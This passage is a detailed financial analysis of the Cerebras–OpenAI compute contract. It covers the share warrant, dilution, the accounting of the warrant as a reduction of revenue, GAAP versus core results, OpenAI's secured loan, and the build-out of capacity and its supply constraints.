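These values change quickly. Earnings Feed's *CBRS* page lists a share price of $82.67 on 20 November and a range of $81.71 to $119.31 over the previous 30 days. During that period, the shares OpenAI bought in July were worth between about $820 million and $1.2 billion.

On 1 December the price jumped again after Cerebras announced a partnership with Nvidia, its largest competitor, in which Nvidia's systems will process users' prompts and Cerebras's will generate the answers. Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) reports gains from 19% to almost 27%, depending on the source. The highest was at a price of $126.11 at 10:40 that morning. At that price, OpenAI's July shares were worth $1.27 billion and all the shares under the original warrant $4.22 billion. Unless OpenAI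 has sold some since July, its holding gained more than $190 million in value that day.

### The warrant as a discount on OpenAI's spending

The warrant in effect gives OpenAI a discount roughly equal to the value of the shares it receives. If the shares vest proportionally, OpenAI would have 18.8 million of them after spending about $20 billion on 750 megawatts. They would be worth 17% of that spending at $185 a share and 9% at $99.56.

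That estimate depends on how many of the delivery shares belong to the first 750 megawatts, which has not been disclosed. At $99.56 a share, the discount would be 5% if almost none of them do and nearly 17% if almost all do. At $185, the range is 9% to 31%. All of these percentages are slightly too high, because Cerebras values the contract at "more than" $20 billion.

If OpenAI bought the full 2 gigawatts, every share would vest, so no assumption about the split is needed. OpenAI would spend about $53 billion at the average price of the first 750 megawatts. The whole warrant would be worth 12% of that spending at $185 a share, or 6% at $99.56.

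The discount falls as OpenAI buys more because it has already received 30% of the warrant for the loan and the market value. For the additional capacity alone, OpenAI would receive a proportional 14.6 million shares, worth $1.5 billion at $99.56 each. That is a discount of a little over 4% on further spending of $33 billion. It seems too small to determine whether OpenAI orders another 1.25 gigawatts, especially since the price of computing could change by much more than 4% before 2029. The incentive would be stronger at a higher share price. At the first day's closing price of $311.07, the same shares would be worth $4.6 billion, or about 14% of the additional spending.

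The calculation values a share received in 2030 as though OpenAI could sell it today. OpenAI will receive most of the remaining shares over several years, and nobody knows what they will be worth by then. It could therefore hardly count on the warrant to pay a particular bill, as it could on a cash discount.

### What dilution costs the other shareholders

When a company issues new shares, each existing share represents a smaller part of the business, which is called dilution. Someone who owned 2.38 million of Cerebras's 238 million shares in August had 1% of the company. If OpenAI buys its remaining 23.4 million shares and nothing else changes, that holding will fall to 0.91% of the company.

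Dilution doesn't harm existing shareholders if the buyer pays a fair price, because the company also gets more money. Cerebras sold 34.5 million shares in its public offering for $6.38 billion before fees (Cerebras, 2026). OpenAI's warrant covers almost as many shares for a total of $334, so the other shareholders' compensation for the dilution has to come from OpenAI's compute contract.

If OpenAI held 12.8% of Cerebras, the other shareholders would hold 87.2%. They would break even if Cerebras were worth about 15% more with the contract and the warrant than without them (1 divided by 0.872 is 1.147). Cerebras had $510 million of revenue in 2025, so a customer committed to spending $20 billion could easily make that much difference, provided that Cerebras earns a profit on the computing. If it doesn't, the other shareholders will have given up part of the company for a contract that loses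 money.

Shareholders have some protection because most of this dilution should occur as OpenAI makes purchases. If OpenAI never orders the additional capacity, the shares attached to it will not vest. However, OpenAI already owns 10 million shares, and Cerebras mentions no way to take them back if later deliveries go badly when it describes the vesting terms.

In its prospectus, Cerebras uses "dilution" in another sense, as companies going public normally do. There it means the difference between the price new investors pay for a share and the net tangible assets (physical and financial assets minus debts) behind it. After the offering, these assets came to $29.51 a share, so the dilution for an investor who paid $185 was $155.49. The calculation leaves out OpenAI's warrant. Including all 33.4 million of its shares would reduce the assets behind each share to about $25.54, adding $3.97 of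 dilution. That is small compared with the original $155.49, which was large because investors were paying for expected profits rather than assets.

### Class N shares and influence without votes

OpenAI receives Class N shares, which have no votes. Cerebras has three classes of common stock with the same economic rights, so a Class N share would receive the same dividend as any other. Class A shares, which trade on the Nasdaq, have one vote each. Class B shares have 20 votes each and belong to those who invested before the public offering, including founders and employees. In its May filing, Cerebras calculated that Class B would have about 99.2% of the votes after the offering.

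OpenAI could eventually own almost twice as many Cerebras shares as Benchmark held after the offering and still have no say in electing directors. Benchmark, a venture capital firm that was among the first investors in Cerebras, held about 8.1% of the company, or about 17 million shares. The stake was worth $3.2 billion at $185 a share, according to Bloomberg Government's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026). Because all the shares held before the offering became Class B, Benchmark had roughly 9% of the votes.

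A Class N share can convert into a Class A share. Cerebras says holders of Class B can convert "at any time" but doesn't use those words for Class N, so OpenAI may have to meet some condition first. Conversion would matter mainly if OpenAI wanted to sell, because only Class A shares trade on the Nasdaq. Based on the share counts from May, converting all 33.4 million shares would give OpenAI only 0.9% of the votes. That percentage would rise as Class B holders sold their shares or converted them to Class A, but it could not come near 12.8% until almost all of them had done so.

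A few per cent of the votes would add little to the influence OpenAI already has over Cerebras. OpenAI sits on the joint committee, is a lender to Cerebras, and will decide whether to order the additional capacity.

The shares give OpenAI some interest in Cerebras's success, but it remains mainly a customer. If Cerebras made an extra dollar of profit by charging OpenAI a dollar more, OpenAI's claim on that profit through its July shares would be about four cents. With the warrant fully vested, the claim would be about 13 cents, so OpenAI would still want the lower price.

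### The reports of a 10% or 12% stake

Shortly before the April filing, The Information reported that OpenAI could receive warrants for up to 10% of Cerebras if its spending reached $30 billion, according to Particle.news' *Cerebras Files for IPO as Reports Tie OpenAI to Multibillion-Dollar Deal*. Other press accounts have put the stake at 12%. Both are reasonable estimates of the most OpenAI could own, and they may differ only because of which shares were counted.

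The figures in Cerebras's prospectus add up to 278 million "fully diluted" shares before the public offering, which counts existing awards and warrants as well as outstanding shares. OpenAI's 33.4 million shares are 12.0% of that total. The offering added 34.5 million shares, which lowers OpenAI's percentage to 10.7%. The 12.8% figure is higher because it leaves out employee options and other awards that Cerebras had not turned into shares by August.

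None of these percentages was OpenAI's stake at the time. It owned no Cerebras shares in April, and it has owned 4.2% of the company since July if it has kept its shares.

The link between a 10% stake and $30 billion of spending is harder to check. At the average price, $30 billion buys 1,125 megawatts. If the shares vest in proportion to capacity, that would bring OpenAI's total to 23.2 million shares, or 9.2% of Cerebras on the August share count, which is close to what The Information reported. Vesting the full warrant would take about $53 billion at the same price, so $30 billion would be enough only if the additional capacity were much cheaper than the first 750 megawatts.

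## How the deal appears in Cerebras's accounts

US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) require Cerebras to subtract the value of OpenAI's warrant shares from its revenue. Accountants call the subtracted amount contra-revenue.

### Why the shares reduce revenue

Accounting rules treat the warrant shares as a price cut unless the customer supplies something separate in return for them. Without this rule, a company could inflate its sales by giving shares to customers who place large orders.

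The deduction involves no cash. Cerebras states in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) that revenue before the deduction "is what the customer is invoiced and pays in cash".

Cerebras first records the value of the vested shares as an asset called "customer warrants", much as a tenant would record rent paid in advance. It then deducts part of that value from revenue, as contra-revenue, each quarter over the life of the customer's orders.

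If Cerebras spreads the value of the shares OpenAI had earned by June 2026, about $823 million on Cerebras's books, evenly over $20 billion of bills, each $100 of computing carries a deduction of about $4. This example also assumes that the $100 of computing costs Cerebras $60 to provide, and that the invoice includes $10 of data-centre costs passed through to OpenAI. Cerebras earned a margin of about 3% on such costs in the first half of 2026, so it keeps about 30 cents of the $10.

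| | Invoice | GAAP accounts | "Core" figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Pass-through costs | $10.00 | $10.00 | left out |
| Value of shares given to OpenAI | none | −$4.00 | left out |
| **Total** | **$110.00** | **$106.00** | **$100.00** |
| Cost of providing all this | | $69.70 | $60.00 |
| Gross profit | | $36.30 | $40.00 |
| Gross margin | | 34% | 40% |

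In this example, OpenAI pays $110 in cash and Cerebras reports revenue of $106. The last column shows Cerebras's "core" measure, which adds back the warrant deduction and leaves out the pass-through costs. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what was sold, differs by six percentage points between the reported and core figures, although both describe the same transaction.

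### Where the $82.02 comes from

The value Cerebras put on each share can be worked out from its balance sheet. Cerebras's *Form 8-K* (2026), the August filing with its second-quarter results, lists customer warrants as an asset worth $152.4 million on 31 December 2025. None of OpenAI's shares had vested by then, but Cerebras had issued G42 a fully vested warrant that month for 1,857,516 Class N shares at a cent each. Dividing the asset by that number of shares gives $82.02 a share. OpenAI received its warrant in the same month, for the same class of shares and at a similarly low price, so each of its shares should have the same value.

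The 10,033,508 shares that OpenAI had earned by June come to $823 million at $82.02 each. The customer warrant asset reached $1,128.4 million at the end of June, after $46.3 million of deductions, so Cerebras must have added about $1,022 million to it in six months. The $199 million beyond OpenAI's shares is consistent with a second G42 warrant, which Cerebras issued in April for 1,655,975 shares. That amount would value the G42 warrant at about $120 a share, the middle of the price range that Cerebras set for its public offering in early May.

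Cerebras also seems to treat the 4.5 million shares that vested when OpenAI made its loan as a discount on computing. It could instead have counted them as a cost of borrowing and recorded them as interest, which would not have reduced revenue. But then their $366 million would not be in the asset, and the April warrant would have to account for $565 million, or $341 a share, at a time when Cerebras was preparing to sell shares for far less.

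### Why the value stays fixed

Cerebras values shares for a customer on the day it grants them and doesn't adjust the figure when the share price changes. The 5.6 million of OpenAI's shares that vested in June were worth about $1.1 billion at the 5 June price of $201.01, but Cerebras valued them at $457 million in its accounts.

The reasoning is that the two companies agreed the price of the computing and the size of the warrant together, when a share was worth $82.02. If the shares rise, OpenAI gains as an investor, but its discount on computing stays the same. The rule also keeps reported revenue steadier, because if Cerebras had to revalue the warrant every quarter, a rise in its share price would lower revenue and a fall would raise it.

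When shares vest only if the customer takes some action, Cerebras counts them once that action becomes probable. It can expect the shares attached to the firm order to vest, but those attached to the optional capacity don't reduce its revenue until an order for that capacity looks likely.

If the delivery shares vest in proportion to capacity, OpenAI would receive another 8.8 million shares under the firm commitment, worth $720 million at $82.02 each. Together with the shares already vested, they would reduce Cerebras's revenue by $1.54 billion over the life of the contract, or nearly 8% of $20 billion. If OpenAI also ordered the remaining capacity, the reduction would grow by $1.2 billion to $2.74 billion. OpenAI's real discount is larger than the one in the accounts whenever Cerebras trades above $82.02.

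Customer warrants made up almost a tenth of Cerebras's total assets at the end of June, and they have value only as long as the customers keep buying. If the OpenAI contract ended early, Cerebras would probably have to write off whatever remained of the OpenAI portion.

### Why 2025 looked profitable

None of this affected the 2025 results, because Cerebras began deducting warrants from revenue only in the first quarter of 2026. Its 2025 net profit of $237.8 million came from another arrangement involving shares and a customer.

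In 2024 Cerebras agreed to sell shares to G42 at a later date for a price set in advance. Unlike OpenAI's warrant, this agreement counted as a liability that Cerebras had to revalue every quarter. The liability grew as Cerebras became more valuable, producing $401.3 million of losses in 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, after the American review of the sale had ended, the liability was extinguished and Cerebras recorded a gain of $363.3 million.

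The gain brought in no cash, and it mostly reversed the previous year's losses. Over the two years, the agreement produced a net paper loss of $37.9 million for Cerebras. The entire gain fell in the second quarter of 2025, when Cerebras reported a profit of $309.5 million. It lost between $22 million and $26 million in each of the other three quarters. Its operating loss grew from $101.4 million in 2024 to $145.9 million in 2025.

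Three different results for 2025 have appeared in the press:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Profit of $237.8 million | Net income under GAAP, including the G42 gain |
| Profit of $87.9 million | Probably the part of net income that belonged to common shareholders |
| Loss of $75.7 million | Cerebras's adjusted figure, without the G42 gain and without employees' stock pay |

The middle figure, $87.9 million, comes from Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026), which calls it net income. It appears to be the common shareholders' portion of the $237.8 million profit. Before the public offering, private investors held preferred shares that were entitled to part of any profit, and there were about twice as many of these as common shares. Common shareholders would then get a little over a third of the profit, and $87.9 million is 37% of $237.8 million.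 Cerebras's August filing divides the profit for the first half of 2025 similarly, with $110.6 million of $285.6 million going to common shareholders. The preferred shares became common stock at the offering, so the distinction no longer appears in the 2026 results.

The $75.7 million loss is closer to how the business performed, but it is a little too low because it excludes $49.8 million of stock awarded to employees, who would presumably have wanted more cash without it. If only the G42 gain is removed, Cerebras lost $125.5 million in 2025.

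### The first three quarters of 2026

The warrants began to matter in the second quarter of 2026. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 110.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| Cloud and other services | 82.8 | 126.0 | 141.9 |
| **Revenue under GAAP** | **193.4** | **180.1** | **210.8** |
| Warrant deduction (added back) | 2.1 | 44.3 | 36.4 |
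| Pass-through revenue (taken out) | 4.1 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| **Core revenue** | **191.3** | **209.9** | **230.9** |
| Gross margin under GAAP | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Net loss | 14.0 | 450.5 | about 160 |

GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter* summarises the first-quarter results, which appeared in late June, after the public offering. The warrant and pass-through amounts for that quarter are the six-month figures in the August filing minus the second-quarter figures. For the third quarter, GAAP revenue and the warrant deduction come from 24/7 Wall St., and core revenue comes from *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), an article in the Chinese securities newspaper 证券时报. Pass-through revenue is the amount needed to reconcile these three figures. The net loss is the reported loss of 67 cents a share multiplied by about 238 million shares.

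GAAP revenue fell 7% between the first and second quarters, while core revenue rose 10%. Most of the difference comes from the warrant deduction, which reached a fifth of core revenue in the second quarter.

OpenAI's warrant can account for less than half of that $44.3 million deduction. Cerebras took $28.0 million of it off hardware revenue, but OpenAI buys a hosted service. The hardware part probably relates to G42, whose two warrants Cerebras had valued at about $350 million in total. That leaves at most $16.2 million for OpenAI. In the third quarter, core hardware revenue was $86 million, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a Chinese business news report. That is about $17 million above the GAAP hardware figure, so OpenAI's part of that quarter's $36.4 million deduction was at most about $19 million.

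These amounts are still higher than they would be if Cerebras spread the write-off of the OpenAI asset evenly over the computing it bills. At $4 for every $100 of computing, a deduction of $16.2 million would imply about $400 million of computing, three times Cerebras's entire core cloud revenue for the quarter. Either Cerebras is writing off the asset faster than it bills OpenAI, or part of the cloud deduction also relates to G42. The August release divides the deduction by type of revenue but not by customer.

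The large second-quarter loss came mainly from employee stock awards and had little to do with OpenAI. Many employees held awards that could vest only once Cerebras went public, so the company recorded years of accumulated cost at once when it did so in May. Stock pay came to $377.0 million in the quarter, close to the $370.9 million Cerebras had told investors to expect for these awards.

In the third quarter Cerebras reported a core net profit of $29.8 million, which 证券时报 describes as a return to profit, but its operations still lost money on the same basis. A gross margin of 20% and operating expenses of $266.2 million imply an operating loss of about $224 million. Adding back the warrant deduction and $155.1 million of stock pay reduces the loss to around $33 million. The profit must have come from outside its operations, most likely from interest on the billions raised in the offering.

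### A miss and a beat from the same results

The press disagreed about whether Cerebras's third quarter had gone well because there are two versions of its revenue. 24/7 Wall St. used the GAAP figure and reported that revenue missed analysts' forecast of $214.7 million by 1.8%. 第一财经 compared the same forecast with core revenue and reported that Cerebras had beaten it, which works out to a margin of 7.5%.

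The second comparison is probably the right one, because Cerebras gives its forecasts in core terms. In August it forecast $214 million to $216 million for the quarter, so analysts who expected $214.7 million were almost certainly predicting core revenue. The comparison of a 20% gross margin with an expected 35.7% may have the same flaw, since Cerebras forecast a core gross margin of 38% to 40%.

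In June Cerebras forecast core revenue of $855 million to $865 million for 2026, with a core gross margin of 38% to 41%. In August it raised these forecasts to $880 million to $890 million and 41% to 43%. In November it raised the revenue forecast again, to $940 million to $960 million. That forecast depends heavily on the fourth quarter, for which Cerebras expects $310 million to $330 million. The midpoint of that range is about 39% above third-quarter revenue, after increases of about 10% in each of the previous two quarters.

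Core revenue is a reasonable guide to how much computing and equipment Cerebras sells. Leaving out pass-through costs is easy to justify, because Cerebras makes almost nothing on them. The case for ignoring the warrants is weaker, because the shares are in effect a discount and core revenue is measured before that discount. Cerebras argues that the deduction for the warrants is "a non-cash, valuation-driven adjustment" and does not reflect its pricing.

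### What pushed the margin down

Gross margin under GAAP fell from 44.6% in the first quarter to 14.2% in the second. The table separates the causes by starting from the core margin and making one adjustment at a time. (Small differences are due to rounding, and a different order would move a point or so between the rows.)

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
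| Core gross margin | 46.5% | 40.6% | −5.9 |
| Customer warrants | −0.6 | −15.9 | −15.3 |
| Pass-through costs | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Employees' stock pay and related tax | −0.5 | −8.8 | −8.3 |
| **GAAP gross margin** | **44.6%** | **14.2%** | **−30.4** |

The warrants caused half of the fall in margin, because they reduce revenue but not costs. The effect was strongest in hardware, where the GAAP margin was 1.8% and the core margin was 38.8%. OpenAI's warrants could account for at most the deduction from cloud revenue, which by itself lowered the company's overall margin by five to seven points.

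Pass-through costs account for less than one percentage point of the fall in gross margin. They add nearly equal amounts to revenue and costs, which lowers the margin but slightly raises gross profit in dollars. This effect should grow as more of OpenAI's capacity comes into service.

Start-up costs are harder to isolate because Cerebras includes them in its core margin and does not list them separately. The company warned in its prospectus that it would spend extra to make cloud capacity available quickly. In a June statement quoted by Glancy Law, a law firm seeking shareholders for a possible lawsuit, Cerebras said it was "temporarily renting" some of its own systems back from an existing customer while it built more. Management said on the first-quarter earnings call that this would lower the cloud margin for a time, according to MarketBeat (2026).

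This gross margin fell from 52.9% to 41.8% on the core measure. If it had stayed at 52.9%, Cerebras would have made about $14 million more gross profit in the second quarter, or nearly seven points of core margin. That is a fair estimate of the start-up costs, though ordinary changes in prices and customers could account for some of it. The total core margin fell by slightly less because cloud services, which earn more than hardware, made up a larger share of sales.

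The third-quarter margin of 20% would have been about 32% without the warrant deduction, and about 34% without both the deduction and pass-through costs. Stock pay for employees who build and run the systems probably accounts for much of the gap between 34% and the 38% to 40% that Cerebras had forecast.

Start-up costs should shrink once Cerebras has enough machines of its own. The warrant deductions will last longer, but they should matter less as sales grow. At the end of June Cerebras classed $167.8 million of its customer warrants as a current asset, which means it expected to deduct that much over the next twelve months, or about $42 million a quarter. That would be 13% of the core revenue forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026. If revenue triples in 2027 as planned, the same deduction would be about 6%, although the shares that vest with each new delivery will add to it.

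## Paying for and delivering the capacity

OpenAI starts paying for capacity only when Cerebras delivers it. By then Cerebras has bought silicon wafers, paid contractors to build them into machines, leased a building with enough electricity, and installed cooling systems and backup generators.

Cerebras would have to spend roughly $2.0 billion to $2.7 billion in advance on equipment for the first 250 megawatts. At the contract's average price of $26.7 million per megawatt, this capacity would bring in about $6.7 billion over its term. If Cerebras earns a gross margin of 40%, close to its recent core margin on cloud services, the capacity will cost about $4.0 billion to provide, and perhaps half to two-thirds of that is equipment bought in advance. OpenAI's fees would take between fifteen months and two years to cover the equipment spending. The second batch is due only a year after the first,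 so Cerebras has to buy the machines for it before fees from the first batch have covered that batch's equipment.

### The loan from OpenAI

OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1.0 billion in January 2026, which on these assumptions is at most half of what the first batch needs. Cerebras told investors that the money would speed up its engineering, manufacturing and data-centre expansion. The loan carries 6% annual interest. Cerebras must repay it over three years, starting once the first 250 megawatts are complete, and finish by the end of 2032.

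If Cerebras completes the first batch on time, it will repay the loan between 2027 and 2029. Even if the batch were three years late, Cerebras would still have three years to repay before the final date.

Cerebras can repay the loan in cash, by providing OpenAI with computing, machines or other services under the purchase contract, or by transferring certain assets to OpenAI. OpenAI waives the interest on any part repaid by means other than cash.

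The waiver is worth about $60 million a year on the full balance, and less as the balance falls. The table assumes Cerebras borrowed exactly $1 billion at the start of 2026 and repays it evenly from 2027 to 2029.

| Year | Average balance | Interest at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1,000 million | $60 million |
| 2027 | $833 million | $50 million |
| 2028 | $500 million | $30 million |
| 2029 | $167 million | $10 million |
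| **Total** | | **$150 million** |

Cerebras would owe this $150 million if it repaid entirely in cash, and nothing if it repaid entirely in computing.

Repaying the loan in computing has no obvious drawback for Cerebras, as long as OpenAI would have bought that computing anyway. Suppose OpenAI owes $100 million for a few weeks of service in 2027. Cerebras can cancel the bill and reduce the loan by $100 million, or it can collect the $100 million and send it back as a loan repayment. Both methods leave it with the same amount of cash before interest, but repaying in computing is cheaper because the interest is waived.

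In practice, then, the loan should be free of interest if the build-out goes reasonably well. The 6% matters mainly if Cerebras can't deliver enough computing or the two companies fall out. (The loan still had a cost, because it caused 4.5 million of OpenAI's warrant shares to vest, which Cerebras valued at about $366 million.)

Repaying OpenAI in computing reduces the cash that Cerebras collects later, when it will be buying equipment for the second and third batches. Spread over three years, the $1 billion debt is about $333 million a year. The first 250 megawatts should earn between $1.7 billion and $2.2 billion a year, so OpenAI would pay for 15% to 20% of that capacity by cancelling debt.

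Cerebras may repay early without a penalty, and it has had enough cash to do so since its public offering in May. But it has little reason to, because repaying in cash would give up both the waiver and the return it could earn by investing the money. For example, $1 billion invested at 4% would earn $40 million a year.

### When OpenAI can demand its money back

The loan is secured, so OpenAI has a claim on particular assets if Cerebras fails to pay. OpenAI also has rights over the account that holds the loan money. Normally, the borrower can spend from such an account until it defaults, and the lender can then tell the bank to block withdrawals. Once Cerebras has spent the money on machines, OpenAI has to rely on whatever other assets secure the loan.

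OpenAI can demand repayment of the loan if the purchase contract ends for any reason except OpenAI's own breach. Secured loans normally also fall due early if the borrower misses a payment or goes bankrupt.

A demand for repayment would have been most dangerous in the first few months. At the end of March 2026, Cerebras had $3.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Converge Digest (2026), and almost a third of that was OpenAI's loan. After the public offering, Cerebras could have repaid the loan from its own cash. By then, losing the contract would have been much worse than repaying the loan, because it would have left Cerebras with expensive machines and long leases but without its main customer.

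Cerebras has other secured lenders besides OpenAI. The agreement for the bank credit line Cerebras arranged in April made Morgan Stanley's lending arm the "collateral agent", so the banks also have a claim on assets. The banks and OpenAI have presumably agreed on who gets paid first from which assets.

### How the loan differs from a customer's deposit

Cerebras has often used customers' money to build what they ordered. It received large advance payments for its machines from G42 and from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Cerebras says in its May filing that these payments and OpenAI's loan reduced its need for working capital, the cash a company needs to operate between paying suppliers and collecting from customers.

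An advance payment is part of the price. If G42 pays $100 million for machines before they exist, Cerebras records an obligation that ends when it delivers them. The payment normally carries no interest or repayment date, and the buyer gets its money back only if the seller fails to deliver. If the seller goes bankrupt, a buyer still waiting for its machines would usually be treated like the other unsecured creditors, unless it had negotiated better terms.

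OpenAI's loan to Cerebras has collateral, an interest rate and a final repayment date. Cerebras owes the money from the start, whether or not it delivers the computing. OpenAI still owes the full price of the computing, but can pay part of it by reducing what Cerebras owes on the loan.

The difference is small if everything goes to plan. OpenAI will have provided $1 billion early and received computing for it, much as a customer with a deposit would. The sum is only about 5% of what OpenAI has agreed to spend. But if Cerebras gets into trouble, OpenAI should recover its money sooner and more fully than G42 or MBZUAI could with an ordinary deposit. That is a considerable advantage because OpenAI depends on Cerebras for years of future capacity.

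### Cerebras's other money

The loan now makes up only about a tenth of the money available to Cerebras, as the table shows.

| When | Source | Amount | Does Cerebras have to repay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Cash and securities it already had | $1.34 billion | No debt outstanding |
| January 2026 | Sale of preferred shares to private investors | $1.0 billion | No |
| January 2026 | OpenAI's loan | $1.0 billion | Yes, in cash or computing |
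| April 2026 | Bank credit line | Up to $0.85 billion | Yes, whatever it draws |
| May 2026 | Public offering, after the banks' discount | $6.23 billion | No |

Without the credit line, these total about $9.6 billion. The figure for the public offering includes the 4.5 million extra shares the banks bought. Cerebras received $180.65 per share after the banks' discount, according to its final prospectus.

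The credit line is a revolving facility, which lets a company borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. Cerebras announced that the facility would run for five years. It also allows for letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a third party if the company doesn't. Data-centre owners often ask new tenants for such guarantees, so the facility may be useful to Cerebras even if it never borrows from it.

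Cerebras began the year with $1.34 billion, received $2.0 billion in January, and had $3.3 billion left at the end of March, which implies that it used less than $100 million net during the quarter. Advance payments from customers may have covered some of its spending, but it had evidently not yet paid for most of the first 250 megawatts.

At the end of June, Cerebras had $6.74 billion in cash and cash equivalents. That figure excludes marketable securities, so the drop from $9.6 billion does not measure the company's spending. (The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026) gives the figure in millions, surely by mistake, since Cerebras had more than $11 billion in total assets.)

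### Leases and the need for more cash

Cerebras is committing to data centres for longer than OpenAI is committed to using them. In September it announced a new site in Mikkeli, Finland, with a seven-year capacity agreement and an estimated €1.0 billion to €1.7 billion of investment in the region, according to Cerebras' *News Releases*. OpenAI's orders run for three or four years, and for five at most. It is unclear whether OpenAI will use the Mikkeli site.

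At an assumed price of $150 per kilowatt a month, or $1.8 million per megawatt a year, leasing data-centre space for 250 megawatts would cost Cerebras $450 million a year. If Cerebras signed a seven-year lease and OpenAI left after three years, Cerebras would still owe $1.8 billion in rent. If OpenAI renewed and stayed for five years in total, Cerebras would owe $900 million. Cerebras probably passes the rent on to OpenAI while OpenAI is using the space, but after that it would need another customer or a subtenant. It could easily find one if data-centre space remains as scarce as it was in 2026, but if OpenAI left because demand for AI computing had fallen, other tenants would probably be hard to find too.

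Cerebras uses little cash to run its business compared with building capacity. Wheatley reports that its core operating loss in the third quarter was 14% of core revenue, compared with the company's forecast of about 24%. Equipment is the main expense, and Cerebras warned in its May filing that expanding its cloud for OpenAI and others would bring "significantly greater capital expenditures".

By the end of 2027 Cerebras should have bought the machines for the first two batches. At the $2.0 billion to $2.7 billion per batch estimated above, they would cost $4.0 billion to $5.3 billion in total, and OpenAI's payments for the first batch could cover part of that. Cerebras had raised or already held $9.6 billion by May, so it should be able to afford the machines.

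Even so, Wheatley reports that Feldman told analysts in November that Cerebras was evaluating its financing options to meet customer demand. The contract with OpenAI helps explain why a company with so much cash might want more. On the same assumptions as before, equipment for all 750 megawatts would cost $6 billion to $8 billion in advance, but Cerebras would spread the spending over three years and cover part of it with fees from capacity already running. It could probably manage that with what it has. If OpenAI ordered the additional 1.25 gigawatts, the equipment would cost another $10 billion to $13 billion, and Cerebras would have to start spending before 2029. It also has to provide capacity for new customers such as Microsoft.

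Cerebras could raise the money by borrowing against OpenAI's take-or-pay contract, with the future payments as security. Selling more shares would avoid interest but dilute existing shareholders. At the 30 November price, Cerebras would have to sell almost twice as many shares as in May to raise the same amount.

### Progress towards the first 250 megawatts

Cerebras began serving OpenAI within weeks of signing the contract. In February 2026 OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark to ChatGPT Pro subscribers. The coding model runs on Cerebras machines at more than 1,000 tokens a second. *Cerebras Systems*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, calls the release the first milestone of the partnership. On 13 August Cerebras announced that it was powering "Ultrafast mode", a new tier of OpenAI's service for developers that ran OpenAI's most capable model at up to 14 times the speed.

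These products show that some of the capacity is in use, and Cerebras's cloud revenue gives a rough idea of how much. In the last quarter of 2025, before deliveries to OpenAI began, cloud and other services brought in $49.8 million. The table counts all growth since then as payment for OpenAI's capacity, at $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt a year.

| Quarter of 2026 | Core cloud revenue | Growth since the end of 2025 | Implied average capacity for OpenAI |
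|---|---|---|---|
| First | $79.8 million | $30.0 million | 14–18 MW |
| Second | $127.7 million | $77.9 million | 35–47 MW |
| Third | $144.9 million | $95.1 million | 43–57 MW |
| Fourth (forecast) | about $234 million | about $184 million | 83–111 MW |

The first-quarter revenue comes from MarketBeat's transcript of the earnings call, and the second-quarter figure comes from Barchart's *Speed Sells Cerebras Cracks the Silicon Ceiling* (2026). For the fourth quarter, the table uses the midpoint of Cerebras's forecast for total core revenue, with hardware sales assumed to stay at their third-quarter level of $86 million.

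These estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because other customers were also buying more cloud computing. They could be too low if OpenAI pays less for the early capacity than for the rest. But even if OpenAI had accounted for all cloud revenue in the third quarter, it would have had only about 65 to 87 megawatts on average. Cerebras was therefore probably well short of half the year's 250 megawatts by the end of September.

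Cerebras could still meet the deadline. Revenue depends on how long capacity has been running, so machines it delivers in the last days of December will add almost nothing to the fourth quarter. But the forecast implies that a large part of the batch, probably more than 100 megawatts, would arrive near the end of the year. That fits the slow start in the backlog's timetable. Cerebras's management has described 2026 as a year of preparation for its backlog of more than $25 billion, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call* (2026).

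Data-centre space was the most visible constraint in the first half of the year. In June, Cerebras's shares fell 10% even though its revenue had nearly doubled. In *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*, Dina (2026) attributed the fall to a shortage of data-centre space that was squeezing profit margins. The shortage may also explain why Cerebras was renting some of its own systems back from a customer at the time, since installed systems already have power and cooling, which can take longer to arrange than the machines themselves.

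By August Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, according to The Energy Mag. OpenAI is due to have 500 megawatts by then, which would leave about 100 for other customers. Amazon plans to put its Cerebras machines in its own buildings, so they shouldn't need any of this space. If the 600 megawatts include electricity for cooling that doesn't count towards OpenAI's order, an overhead of one-fifth would use up the whole difference.

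Space under contract may also be late. The owner of a planned data centre still has to finish the building and get it connected to the grid, and Cerebras then has to install and test its machines before OpenAI starts paying. Since the OpenAI contract limits the number of sites in each batch, Cerebras can't easily replace one large, late data centre with many small ones.

### Wafers and assembly

Cerebras designs its chips and relies on a single foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to produce the wafers. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes them on a process it calls 5-nanometre. Cerebras told investors that several components and other manufacturing steps also depend on a single supplier, and that it generally has no long-term capacity commitments from its suppliers. It has therefore promised OpenAI three years of deliveries without matching supply commitments.

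The number of wafers is modest, since the first 250 megawatts need at most 10,000 and TSMC processes millions a year. Cerebras is a small customer, so it has little influence if larger ones want the same production lines. That is a greater danger than TSMC being unable to make enough wafers. Moving to another foundry would be slow, because Cerebras would have to adapt its design to a different process and get the new manufacturer to wire the chips together across the wafer. TSMC also makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, where an earthquake or a conflict could interrupt supply.

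The CS-4 should reduce the number of wafers Cerebras needs to fill OpenAI's order, because the order is measured in megawatts and each wafer in the new machine draws twice the power.

Cerebras's chips also don't need the stacked memory that GPU makers compete for, so the company avoids one common bottleneck. According to Wheatley, Feldman told analysts in November that long waits for GPUs were creating an opportunity for Cerebras, particularly in hardware sales.

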